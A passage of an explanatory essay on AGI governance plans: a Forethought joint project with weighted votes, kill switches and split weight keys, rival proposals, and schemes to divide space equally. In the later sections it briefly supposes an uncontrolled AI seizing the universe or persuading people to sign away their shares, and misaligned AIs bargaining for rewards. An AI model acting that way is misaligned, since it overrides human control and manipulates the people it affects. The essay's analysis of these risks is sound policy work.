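Now suppose the United States wants to deploy the resulting model. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agree, but Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands think the model is unsafe. If the eight smaller founders have equal shares, each has 1.875% of the votes. The American side therefore has 59.5% of the votes and five founders, which is too few of both. If it won another 8% from the countries that had bought shares, it would have enough votes, at 67.5%, but would still be one founder short.

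The draft treaty at the end of the plan omits the founders' condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the extra 8% would be enough to deploy the model. The United States could overrule all eight other founders with the help of non-founding countries that had 15% between them.

Another gap in the plan could give the United States a two-thirds majority by itself. Companies could buy some of the 23%, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. The treaty should therefore fix the American vote at 52% whoever buys the shares.

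The two-thirds rule would also prevent the other members from punishing the United States if it broke the treaty. Enforcement is a major decision, so it needs two-thirds of the votes, and the other members have only 48% between them.

During the Intelsat talks, delegates disagreed about what would happen if a proposal for a separate satellite system won some support but less than two thirds. Papers published by the U.S. State Department show that the Americans would have treated such a proposal as rejected, while others read the text differently. An AGI treaty would need to state clearly whether a model stays switched off while members argue about it.

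### Kill switches and a divided key

The founders would have two physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Decrypting them would require six of the nine founders.

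Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. In the same way, it takes six points to determine a curve of the form

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

because it has six unknown coefficients. The project would make k the secret key, choose the other coefficients at random, and give each founder one point on the curve. Any six founders could put their points together and solve for k. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, like hours on a clock, which ensures that five founders learn nothing about the key.

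Dividing the key would slow down a takeover but could not undo one. It protects the weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Unless special hardware prevented it, the operators of an American data centre could copy the decrypted weights. American engineers who had built the first model might also be able to build another.

Kill switches are a stronger threat, as long as the other founders can use them. American troops could surround a data centre and cut its outside connections, so the switch would have to work without a signal from abroad. The founders would also need to act before the United States had copied the system elsewhere. Once their own hospitals and power grids depended on the project, they might hesitate to shut it down. The switches are also dangerous, because a single government could threaten to turn everything off unless it got its way.

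Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse to accept the switches. Lukas Finnveden suggests a milder version in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. This would remove the opportunity for blackmail, but if the United States owned half of the chips, it would keep half of the project's computing power after a breakup, which might be enough to dominate the others. It is harder to say whether any arrangement can keep partners vulnerable to each other after AGI, a problem Intelsat's members never faced.

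The promise to renegotiate has a similar weakness. The draft treaty would require permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought hopes that advanced AI could help write them. But as with a temporary US–China deal, the stronger party might dictate the new terms. By contrast, when Intelsat's permanent terms took effect, its other members had begun to catch up with the United States.

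### Why the United States might join

The plan would let the United States run the project from day to day and give other countries a say in only a few decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that this arrangement would provide most of the benefits of an international project and be easier for the United States to accept.

Partners could help pay for the project. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would owe at least $520 billion of that, and the eight other founders together would owe about $150 billion. Their contribution would help, but the four biggest-spending American technology companies spend that much in under three months at their 2026 rate, so money is probably not the main reason to bring in partners.

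Chips give the United States a better reason to join. It never depended on its allies for satellite technology, but it now relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips and on Taiwan's TSMC for the chips themselves. Allies could promise a secure supply if the United States joined, or threaten to sell to China if it didn't. Forethought recommends that the allies form a coalition first, as the Europeans did before the Intelsat talks. The allies might also threaten to build a rival AGI, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

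These threats would be risky for countries that rely on American military protection. Forethought replies that the threats need not be very believable, because the United States would have to concede so little under the plan. That is a reasonable argument for the simple voting rules, but the kill switches and the founders' veto would require much larger concessions. The United States therefore has most reason to reject the parts of the plan that protect the other members.

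The allies' leverage will shrink if the United States builds its own chip industry or buys enough chips to finish AGI. But American leaders may not take a joint project seriously until they expect an intelligence explosion, and Forethought thinks they probably won't expect one. They may therefore become willing to negotiate only when they no longer need partners.

### Putting all the power in one project

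A single project would end the race between American companies, but it would also remove the companies that might keep one another in check. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. Fewer outside experts could expose wrongdoing, and someone could more easily build an AI secretly loyal to them. The project would also have no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems to the public.

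The jointly owned project could license its models to many companies and let them compete for customers. But its managers could cancel the licences, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling to survive. Forethought asks what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and says no plan it has seen comes close to being robust enough.

The 2026 plan is partly an answer to that question, because foreign governments with kill switches are harder to dismiss than an American oversight board. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone. It recommends that Congress set up a board of technical experts who could forbid training a new model, and that technical staff as well as leaders be able to call an emergency halt. These are sensible precautions for any project,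 but a president who controlled Congress could abolish the board.

Whether the international plan is an improvement depends on what would happen without it. If the US government would take over AGI development anyway, bringing in eight other democracies would make a dictatorship less likely. Forethought thinks a government would probably step in, hastily and without allies, if a private company came close to AGI. But if several well-regulated companies would otherwise stay independent, the plan would concentrate power unnecessarily. Open Global Investment, which would let investors everywhere buy shares in private AI companies, would at least allow more than one company to survive.

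In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a more centralised project. One highly secure laboratory, in a neutral country such as Singapore, would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would order cloud companies to block any other training run above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft, and would keep advanced chips from countries that refused to cooperate. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and stop whenever it could not prove that the next step was safe.

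All members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the first benefits to be scientific discoveries such as new medicines, which are easy to share because one country can use a discovery without leaving less for others. They said members should also divide later profits equitably, but gave no formula. They recognised that admitting researchers from every country would make secrets harder to keep, and suggested letting all countries join the ban but only some take part in the most sensitive research.

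MAGIC puts safety ahead of speed more clearly than Forethought's plan does. But anyone who captured the laboratory would have the world's only advanced AI, and Singapore could not defend the laboratory against a great power. The MAGIC paper deliberately does not cover how to persuade countries to accept the ban.

### The cost of slow decisions

A committee of governments might fall behind a rival or respond too late to a dangerous model. An intelligence explosion could be over in the time Intelsat's members needed to settle their terms. They took two years to agree on temporary terms and another four, from 1969 to 1973, to negotiate permanent ones and bring them into force.

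Even Intelsat's 60-day wait could be too long. Forethought has estimated that the number of AI systems could grow 25-fold a year, which would mean a rise of about 70% in 60 days. The plan is meant to limit such delays by letting the United States make ordinary decisions alone.

Deploying a model would need broad agreement, so a deadlock would have the useful effect of keeping a doubtful model off the market. But an AI can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, and the draft treaty's list of major decisions does not include stopping a training run. The United States could continue a run with its 52% of the vote, and its partners could stop it only by using their kill switches. A better rule would let a minority of founders impose a short pause, perhaps a month, without letting them block the project indefinitely.

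### Leaving China out

China would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not agree to it. Forethought proposes inviting China to join later, and leaving Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. The drawback is that Taiwan, home to the world's most important chipmaker, would have no founder's vote.

China would gain little by cooperating. If it stayed outside the project in good standing, it would receive about 1% of the profits, although it has 17% of the world's people. It could buy the entire 23% on sale and still be unable to block a major decision alone. In return, it would need permission to train its own most advanced models. In the logarithmic model of a US–China deal, a guaranteed 1% of all future resources is roughly the least China should accept if it had an even chance of winning the race. But the 1% of profits would not be guaranteed,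 because China's rival would control the project and could stop the payments.

If China refused, the project would try to cut it off from advanced chips. Forethought warns that centralising Western development could prompt China to merge its own projects, try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan. A bigger Western lead might let the project slow down at the most dangerous moment. But if leaders had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to stop.

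*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a state with a decisive advantage could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy. China might fear that a group of nine countries led by the United States would do this, even if the group promised to respect its sovereignty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council, on the grounds that no agreement can work without both.

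In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American AI laboratory with a leading Chinese one and giving the joint laboratory more money and computing power than any competitor. As long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead, each country would know that it had access to the best AI in the world. They argue that a promise to share their best models would not be enough, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one.

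The laboratory would build one basic model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also have roughly equal amounts of computing power to run their versions, because a country with 10,000 times fewer chips could run 10,000 times fewer copies. This would preserve two independent powers, unlike a plan to build a single superintelligence that both countries control.

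Either government could still run a secret project, keeping some of its best researchers at home or using its copy of the joint model to design a better one. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory's size to keep it ahead, but an intelligence explosion might let a smaller project overtake it. Equal computing power would be difficult to check and even harder to maintain, because each country would have a reason to build extra data centres.

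The partners would also have to agree on what the basic model should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) points out that if two nations cannot agree on a policy for a jointly owned AI, each may prefer to build its own, which could start the arms race they wanted to avoid. Making two versions would help with disagreements over censorship or political opinions, but not with disagreements over whether the model was safe enough to release.

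### Forethought's own doubts

Forethought calls its plan tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong. It worries that such an unusual organisation would make poor decisions and that the project would concentrate power. It does not currently intend to develop the idea further.

The plan's author has also become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, in which case the first project to build AGI might not gain so much power over everyone else. He also thinks it more likely that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons, which would weaken the case for slowing them down by putting governments in charge.

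He still thinks the details are worth working out now, because a sudden scare could persuade governments to set up an international project within months. They would then have little time to notice if a draft treaty left out the founders' veto.

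## An equal share of space for every person

Most people would get little from the plans described so far. A few writers have suggested giving every living person an equal claim on cosmic resources instead. No government appears to have taken up the idea.

### How much there is to share

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that spacecraft from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that is 2.5 galaxies each, or 250 billion stars if a typical galaxy has 100 billion. If people never get beyond the Milky Way, each share falls to 12.5 stars.

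*If the stars were given out today*, an online essay, calculates how many stars people would get if stars were divided in proportion to present wealth. The world's private wealth was about $450 trillion in 2022, so a person would get about 4.4 million stars for each dollar they owned, or a whole galaxy for $22,500. If only the Milky Way were divided, a person would get one star for every $4,500 they owned. The table compares the two ways of dividing space.

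| Wealth today | Share of people | Galaxies each | Stars each, if people can reach only the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 6 | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 79 | 400 |
| Equal division | 100% | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Anyone with less than about $56,000, which includes most people, would get more from an equal division of space than from one in proportion to wealth. Elon Musk became the first dollar trillionaire when SpaceX went public in June 2026, according to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026). A division in proportion to wealth would give someone with a trillion dollars more than 40 million galaxies.

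These numbers are rough. The Milky Way may have several times as many stars as the essay assumes, and estimates of the world's wealth differ by tens of trillions of dollars. The biggest uncertainty is whether anyone will ever leave the Milky Way, which changes every share by a factor of 20 billion.

A distant galaxy might also be worth little to an owner who stayed at home. Because space is expanding, a probe could arrive at the furthest galaxies within its reach but never send anything back to Earth. The owner would have to move there, or care about what other people did there.

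### Splitting the Sun

A smaller version would cover only the solar system. *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026), a post that tentatively credits the idea to the philosopher Will MacAskill, would give each person ownership of one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, about 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now.

Anyone could collect sunlight for free, up to their own share. A company whose solar panels collected more would have to rent the extra from other people. Each owner would set a price in a central register. The state would match the company with the cheapest share still available and bill the company, with the money going to that share's owner. People could live on this rent even if nobody needed their labour. Companies would find it hard to cheat because solar panels are difficult to hide.

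One worry in the post is that charging rent too early would discourage companies from building solar panels in space that would make energy cheaper for everybody. This may not be a serious problem, because while companies used only 1% of the sunlight, billions of owners would compete to rent out the rest, and the price would fall to almost nothing. But the owners would then earn almost nothing until most of the sunlight was in use, and by then the companies or countries collecting it might be powerful enough to stop paying.

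A single government could plausibly police this scheme, since sunlight takes only about four hours to reach Neptune. Forethought points out that galaxies would be much harder to police, because news of a conquest could take millions of years to spread. The Sun scheme avoids this problem by excluding other stars, which would encourage people to settle them and leave nearly everything in the Milky Way to whoever got there first.

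### The tickets in AI 2040

The most detailed proposal is in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026 and describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The plans for space are in an epilogue and a supplement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group kept the plans out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange.

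Readers who have discussed the epilogue and supplement online describe the main terms as follows:

- Delegates with superintelligent AI advisers negotiate a treaty covering the reachable universe.
- Each person receives a ticket worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of it, or two galaxies.
- Owners can sell their tickets for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period.
- One plan would reserve 10% of the resources for people who had behaved altruistically.
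- Another option would hand out a tenth of the resources at once, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium, and so on.
- Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, would limit what owners could do.

According to a line quoted in the discussion of *AI 2040*, the supplement concedes that defining slavery and torture might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). For example, somebody would have to decide which experiences count as bad, and whether a bad experience is acceptable if a very good life depends on it.

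One reader asked why the delegates would not have their AIs solve the rest of moral philosophy before signing anything. An author replied that people should mostly leave such questions to AIs by then, and that the epilogue gave specific terms only to make the idea concrete. The tickets are therefore best read as an example of a tolerable outcome. The author also admitted that making AIs good at philosophy could be very hard, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

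The treaty also comes after superintelligence, so it is not strictly an advance agreement. The delegates can still bargain in 2040 only because the earlier US–China deal stopped any one party from winning outright. Without that deal, people would need a promise about their tickets before the race ended.

Humanity would lose very little at first by holding most of the resources back. The expansion of space puts a few more galaxies out of reach each year, so if nobody launched a probe for a thousand years, humanity would lose roughly one galaxy in five million. That loss seems small compared with the benefit of having a thousand years to notice mistakes. Deciding who would guard the unallocated galaxies in the meantime is a harder problem, because anyone who sent probes early could take them.

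### Equal shares or some other rule

Nobody made the galaxies, so it is hard to argue that anybody has earned more of them than anyone else. People usually defend inequality on the grounds that it rewards effort and talent or that markets need it to work. Both reasons would be much weaker once machines did nearly all the work. AI companies' investors could reply that they paid for the technology that made the galaxies reachable, but their shares would already have made them extremely rich on Earth.

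Equal tickets also have a political advantage. According to the scenario, governments are unlikely to redistribute existing wealth on a huge scale. Handing out galaxies takes nothing from anyone, because the galaxies have no owners yet. But if people can sell their tickets, the rich may buy most of them, and the result could eventually resemble the division by wealth.

Rewarding good behaviour would give people a reason to do good before AGI. If ten million people qualified for the 10% reserved for altruists, each would get 200 galaxies, about ninety times what each person would get from an equal split of the rest. A prize that large would attract people who were good at looking altruistic, and whoever judged the applications would have enormous power. A small group could also be rewarded by mistake, and there would be no later round to correct the mistake.

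Space could also be divided by need. Some people want to live an ordinary human life near their friends and would have no use for a galaxy. A treaty could guarantee everyone enough for a long and comfortable life, which would take a tiny fraction of what is available, and then divide the rest among people with larger ambitions. But anyone can claim to have large ambitions, and people who turn down a galaxy when they are young might want one thousands of years later.

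Some people object to individual shares altogether because of what others might do with them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario didn't want to hand large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, and preferred to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected for longer, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. Another participant found this appealing but noted that many people don't trust a version of themselves that has been thinking for a thousand years, because it might want things that seem alien to them now. Equal shares are at least simple enough for most people to understand and see as fair, which matters a good deal for a treaty that billions of people would have to accept.

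### Newborns, copies and AI systems

A ticket for each living person leaves out everyone born later. Suppose a treaty instead redivided the galaxies each year so that newborns got an equal share. If the population grew by 1% a year, each person would still have about 12 million stars after a thousand years, but only one after about 2,600 years. No division can keep up with steady growth for long, so a treaty would have to limit the number of new claims or make parents provide for their children out of their own share.

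Copying would make the problem much worse. If people could run as software and the law counted every copy as a person, someone who made a million copies of themselves could claim about one nine-thousandth of the Sun's output instead of one nine-billionth. *Splitting the Sun Equally* points out that this person could archive the copies after securing the larger share.

The law could treat all copies of a person as one owner. This would remove the incentive to make copies to gain a larger share, but it would be harsh on a copy that had lived separately for a century and become somebody else. It would also do nothing about people who had thousands of children and raised them to obey. A treaty could handle both problems better if it handed out resources in stages, because later rounds could close loopholes people had found in earlier ones.

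One variant would now allocate only the space within 1,000 light years of Earth, and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a future competition or civic process. The first shell probably contains little more than ten million stars, so hundreds of people would share each one. Almost all of space would remain open for people who do not exist yet.

AI systems may also have claims to resources. The AI Futures Project suggests rewarding misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, if they cooperate with people. A reader asked why aligned AIs would get nothing. Another replied that an aligned AI wants what people want, so giving it more resources would just be doing what people already wanted. An author agreed with the first reader that aligned AIs should also be rewarded, partly because many systems would fall between aligned and misaligned, but said more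 research was needed on how to do it.

Rewarding only misaligned systems would be a bad policy, because an AI that admitted to having different goals would get more than one that didn't have them. Giving every AI a ticket would not work either, since a developer can run millions of copies of one model, and AIs would soon hold nearly all the tickets. Any share for AIs would have to go to a model or family of models, regardless of how many copies were running.

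### One galaxy or a thousand

In AI 2040, even the poorest people are rich by present standards. Governments pay everyone a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. The epilogue accepts that some people may permanently have far more of space than others. This inequality can look like a harmless difference in luxuries if even the poorest have a galaxy.

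Critics answer that galaxies can provide longer life as well as luxuries, because every mind needs energy and the supply is finite. A person with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as a person with one. On this view, a permanent underclass would die a thousand times sooner because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade AGI arrived. Poor people in rich countries rarely starve today, but some still die because they cannot afford medicine or a home.

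How bad this is depends on how people value very long lives. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The stars in one galaxy could supply that much power for roughly 10⁴⁶ years if their owner could capture and store all their energy. On the logarithmic scale that Forethought used for the US–China deal, where each tenfold increase counts as one step, going from a life of 100 years to one of 10⁴⁶ years is worth 44 steps, and living a thousand times longer than that is worth only three more. But if every year counts equally, the person with one galaxy gets only 0.1% of what the richer person gets.

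Few people can reliably judge the difference between 10⁴⁶ and 10⁴⁹ years. Power is a more immediate reason to worry about inequality. Someone with a thousand times as many resources could pay for a larger army, or persuade governments to change the rules in their favour, and so take from people who have less. A small inequality might grow until the poorest had no galaxy at all. Limiting how much one owner could hold or banning the sale of tickets would address this directly.

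### Could publishing a plan start a scramble?

If people believe that their wealth when AGI arrives will fix their share of the universe for ever, they have a strong reason to get rich quickly, and might take reckless risks or oppose safety rules that would delay their gains. Some critics of AI 2040 think the epilogue encourages this, and jokes about needing to "escape the permanent underclass" were already common online. The supplement recognises part of this danger, warning that people who expected a division by bargaining power would spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risks.

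Governments and companies do not seem to need forecasts about galaxies to see the value of reaching space early. When SpaceX went public, Musk announced plans for 100,000 satellites and for data centres in space. On November 3, 2026, President Trump issued a declaration of American aspirations to settle the solar system and beyond, according to Smith's *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (2026).

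The choice of rule probably matters more than whether anyone publishes it. Division by wealth or bargaining power rewards people for grabbing things beforehand. An equal division avoids this if the treaty counts only people alive on some past date, so that nobody gains by having more children or making copies. If many people expected equal shares, they would have less reason to rush. The epilogue's tickets start out equal, but readers who expect the rich to buy them all will still have a reason to get rich.

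### Would anyone honour the claims?

A more basic objection is that a ticket to a galaxy may be worthless even if it was issued fairly. Property is an entry in a government's records, and it matters only because the government can use force against people who ignore it. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. A chief executive with a superintelligent AI loyal to him would be unlikely to step down because the board had a legal right to dismiss him, or to give up two galaxies because a stranger had a ticket to them.

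An AI that nobody controlled would have even less reason to hand over the universe. Even if it respected contracts, it could probably persuade people to sign their shares away. Several such AIs might recognise one another's property to avoid fighting, but they would not have to recognise anyone else's, just as humans build houses on land that dogs have marked as their territory.

The tickets clearly would not survive an AI takeover. People who favor planning for them reply that nothing else would either, so people should plan for the cases in which their choices matter. Their choices matter if AIs are aligned, or if several powers remain.

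The first possibility is that developers succeed in making AIs follow a published set of rules, such as serving their users and obeying the law. These AIs would neither seize everyone's property nor redistribute it. They would help existing governments through the transition, and the new legal order would develop from the old one. A chief executive who wanted to change the rules in secret would need help from the staff who train the AI, and shareholders and the government would have strong reasons to stop him.

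This is plausible but not very reassuring. Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyalists, and a chief executive also chooses who fills key posts. A whole company might agree to favour itself over everyone else. Ordinary shareholders would have little say over an AI's values during an intelligence explosion that lasted a few months, and people who held only a ticket would have none.

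An AI might instead care directly about everyone's interests. It would then have little reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when AGI arrived, but it might well respect an equal division that most people had accepted. Equal claims therefore seem more likely than existing wealth to survive under such an AI, although it could also share things fairly without any tickets.

If several powers remain, property can survive even without a government above them. Wolf packs largely keep out of one another's territories. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained such behaviour with a simple game. Two animals meet at a territory worth V. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C. Suppose that all the others follow the rule "fight if you were here first, otherwise give way", and that each animal is the owner half the time. An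 animal that also follows the rule gets V/2 on average. One that always fights gets

V/2 + (V − C)/4,

which is less than V/2 whenever C is greater than V. If the territory is worth 10 and an injury costs 30, respecting property yields 5 on average and always fighting yields 0.

The animals in this game are evenly matched. An intruder that was sure to win without being hurt would gain 10 by attacking and nothing by giving way. The game therefore explains why the United States and China might respect each other's galaxies after AGI, but not why either would respect an individual's.

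Individuals might still benefit from a system that strong parties maintain for their own sake. A person of modest means can sometimes win a lawsuit against a large corporation, partly because corporations rely on the same courts. If a superpower confiscated its citizens' tickets, other powers might wonder whether it would respect their property. But strong parties can agree to recognise only one another's claims, as Spain and Portugal did in the Treaty of Tordesillas.

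## Selling, insuring and betting on future shares

Before AGI arrives, a person who expects a share of space could sell it for cash, use it to insure against a disappointing future, or bet it on a question that nobody can answer yet. Both sides can gain from such deals, but an equal division might not last long if many people sold cheaply. Russia tried a similar division in 1992, when it offered every citizen an equal voucher for shares in state companies.

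### Insurance against a small future

Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who don't know how rich they will be. Total wealth is equally likely to turn out large, in which case each of them gets 100 units, or small, in which case each gets 10. Annie doesn't mind risk, so she cares only about her average wealth. Bob, like the governments in the model of a US–China deal, cares about the order of magnitude of his wealth, so he would accept a guaranteed 31.6 units in place of a gamble that pays 55 on average.

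Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the future is large, and Annie agrees to pay him 8 if it is small.

| | Large future | Small future | Average | Guaranteed amount they would value equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 44 | 35.5 |

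Bob gives up 11 units on average but is still better off, because 8 extra units matter more to him in a small future than 30 do in a large one.

Few people are as willing as Annie to risk ending up with 2 units, so the most likely sellers of this insurance are people with a cause that could use any amount of money. Forethought sees this as an advantage, because the sellers could do more for their cause on average while everyone else got more security. But the deal also makes shares unequal in the future with the most to divide, where Annie would have nearly twice as much as Bob. If many people made Bob's choice, those with grand plans would own a much larger share of space than their share of the population.

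### Bets on moral questions

People can also trade because they would have more use for resources if a particular idea turned out to be true. Suppose Ava and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that the best future is the one with the most total well-being. Ava believes that each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good if this is true than if it is false. Ben values resources equally in both cases. Each of them has 50 units either way.

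Ben sells Ava the 50 units he would have if the view is correct, in return for 6 of the units she would have if it is wrong. Fair odds would give him about 5.6, so his average holding rises slightly, from 50 to 50.4 units. Ava expects to do nearly twice as much good, about 1,040 on her scale instead of 545.

Ava cannot get more from Ben, because he has nothing left to sell her in that case. In a large market she could buy from many people. At fair odds, one unit payable only in an outcome of probability q costs q/(1 − q) units payable in the opposite outcome. Somebody who starts with w units either way, and gives up everything they would have in the opposite outcome, ends up with

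w + w(1 − q)/q = w/q.

With q at 0.1, Ava's 50 units become 500 if the view is correct, and she has nothing if it is wrong. If each unit does m times as much good when the view is correct, her expected good rises by a factor of

m/(qm + 1 − q).

For m = 100, the factor is about 9.2. However large m is, the factor cannot exceed 1/q, or 10, because she can buy at most 500 units. Betting therefore does little for somebody whose favoured view is already likely to be true. At q = 0.5, it can at most double their impact.

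Someone also has to decide who has won the bet, and people rarely settle moral questions firmly enough for the loser to pay. Forethought suggests an AI arbiter. The two sides would pick a developer they both trust, agree on the wording of the question and a date, and test the developer's model for fairness and rigour. On that date the model would weigh the arguments and either rule for one side or cancel the bet. The same method could settle a bet about which theory of consciousness is right.

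An AI arbiter has no personal ties to the bettors, and both sides can check how it has answered similar questions. But the model's conclusion settles the bet, even if it is wrong. If galaxies were at stake, the developer might also be tempted to train the model to favour one side. A panel of models from rival developers would be harder to rig.

### What a court would enforce

Annie's deal is worthless to her if Bob can keep his 30 units. He cannot leave them with a third party in advance, because he doesn't have them yet.

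American law lets workers transfer future wages from an existing job. But a transfer of rights under a contract that does not yet exist "operates only as a promise", according to a standard summary of contract law quoted by USLegal. The buyer does not own the income when it arrives and has to rely on the seller to hand it over. A court may still enforce the transfer once the income arrives if the deal was fair, the buyer paid for it and it does not violate public policy, according to another USLegal page.

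Judges have been wary of such deals. *Assignment Of Contract Rights Not Yet Acquired*, part of an old legal treatise, describes a Pennsylvania case about a worker who had signed away future wages with no time limit. The court said, "a man may not sell himself into slavery." Germany's Civil Code is stricter. Its *Division 3. Contractual obligations* voids any contract to transfer one's future property or any fraction of it.

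Forethought concludes that common-law courts would not recognise a deal over a handout that nobody has yet promised. This may be slightly too pessimistic about the United States, where such a deal has some legal force if it is fair and the buyer has paid. Requiring fairness would also help someone who had sold a galaxy for $500, but it would worry honest insurers, because almost any price agreed before AGI could look unfair afterwards.

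### Auctions, handouts and shares nobody can sell

If a government auctions the stars, people can bet with money they already have. Radio spectrum is a precedent. Nobody could own part of it early in the twentieth century. People treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke. The first American auction raised more than $600 million, later ones raised tens of billions, and companies now routinely trade spectrum licences.

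Before those auctions, a start-up hoping to enter the mobile phone business could have bet an established company that the auctions would take place. Each company would have left $10 million with a third party. If the auctions went ahead, the start-up would have had $20 million to bid with. Otherwise, the established company would have received the money. Forethought is not sure that anyone made such a bet.

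Equal tickets would be harder to trade in advance. If they were worth far more than everything people own today, bets in today's money would be tiny by comparison. To bet more, people would have to promise future income, and courts are reluctant to enforce such promises.

If nobody could sell their share, or a public agency managed space for everyone, people could trade only influence. Most democracies ban the sale of votes, but legislators often swap votes, and American voters can in effect legally swap theirs too. Ava could promise to support Ben's plans for space if her moral view proved wrong, in return for his support for her plans if it proved right.

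So auctions make private deals easiest, but they favour people who are already rich. A handout is fairer, and the law partly protects it from early trading until people receive their shares and can sell them.

### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, every Russian could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles from a savings bank for 25 rubles, about five American cents. Russians had picked up almost 97% of the vouchers by the end of January 1993, according to Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who advised the programme. The holder of a voucher could sell it, put it into an investment fund, or exchange it for shares when the state auctioned a company.

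The government had reasons to allow sales. In the World Bank book *Russia*, Lieberman and Nellis (1995) explain that poor people might need cash more than shares and that a ban would have created a black market. Trading also allowed large shareholders to emerge.

A Russian privatization voucher sold for less than $10 in the first half of 1993 and for more than $20 that November. The price then moved with political news, falling from nearly 50,000 rubles in late March 1994 to 20,000 by June 1, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*. At early 1993 prices, all of Russian industry was worth only about $5 billion, as much as one large American company. Boycko and colleagues thought the value was so low mainly because buyers expected managers, workers and the government to take nearly all the profits before outside shareholders received anything. They thought outdated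 factories explained only a small part of it.

In a poll reported in June 1994 by The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*, about 46% of respondents had invested their vouchers, 30% had sold them for cash, 12% had given them away, and 12% had done nothing with them. These figures suggest that most people did not sell, contrary to Forethought's claim that most sold almost immediately for trivial sums. Some of the investors lost everything because they had chosen unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the money.

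Citizens would not have gained control even if nobody had sold. In more than three quarters of companies, the staff chose an option that let workers and managers buy 51% of the shares cheaply before the auction. The average company then auctioned only about 22% of its shares. Two small surveys, covering 55 companies in all, found that insiders owned an average of 61% and 70%. Managers often controlled the workers' votes as well. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 voucher funds for *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* and found that the funds had little influence because insiders controlled the companies.

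Historians disagree about how much the vouchers contributed to the later concentration of wealth. Many critics put more blame on "loans for shares", a scheme of 1995–96 in which selected investors lent the government about $800 million and ended up with stakes in 12 large companies. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, argues that the scheme explains little of that concentration, since only eight of Russia's 87 billionaires in 2008 had any connection to it. Gazprom, the state gas company, gave away stock worth about $2.5 billion for vouchers, at least $1 billion of it to its own managers and workers. But Treisman attributes the later fortunes mainly to rising commodity prices, better-run companies and a booming stock market.

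Kraakman, Black and Tarassova, who had once supported rapid privatisation, are harsher about the programme in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000). They argue that selling companies so quickly, without good controls on self-dealing, encouraged managers and controlling shareholders to enrich themselves. Boycko and colleagues had defended the generous terms for insiders as the only way to get the programme past its opponents.

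These accounts suggest that ordinary people's decisions to sell played a fairly small part in making a few people billionaires. By Treisman's figures, a basket of Russian shares bought in November 1995 would have been worth about 35 times as much in May 2008, so $10 of shares would have grown to about $350. That is a real loss for someone who sold, but it is far too small to explain the billionaires' fortunes.

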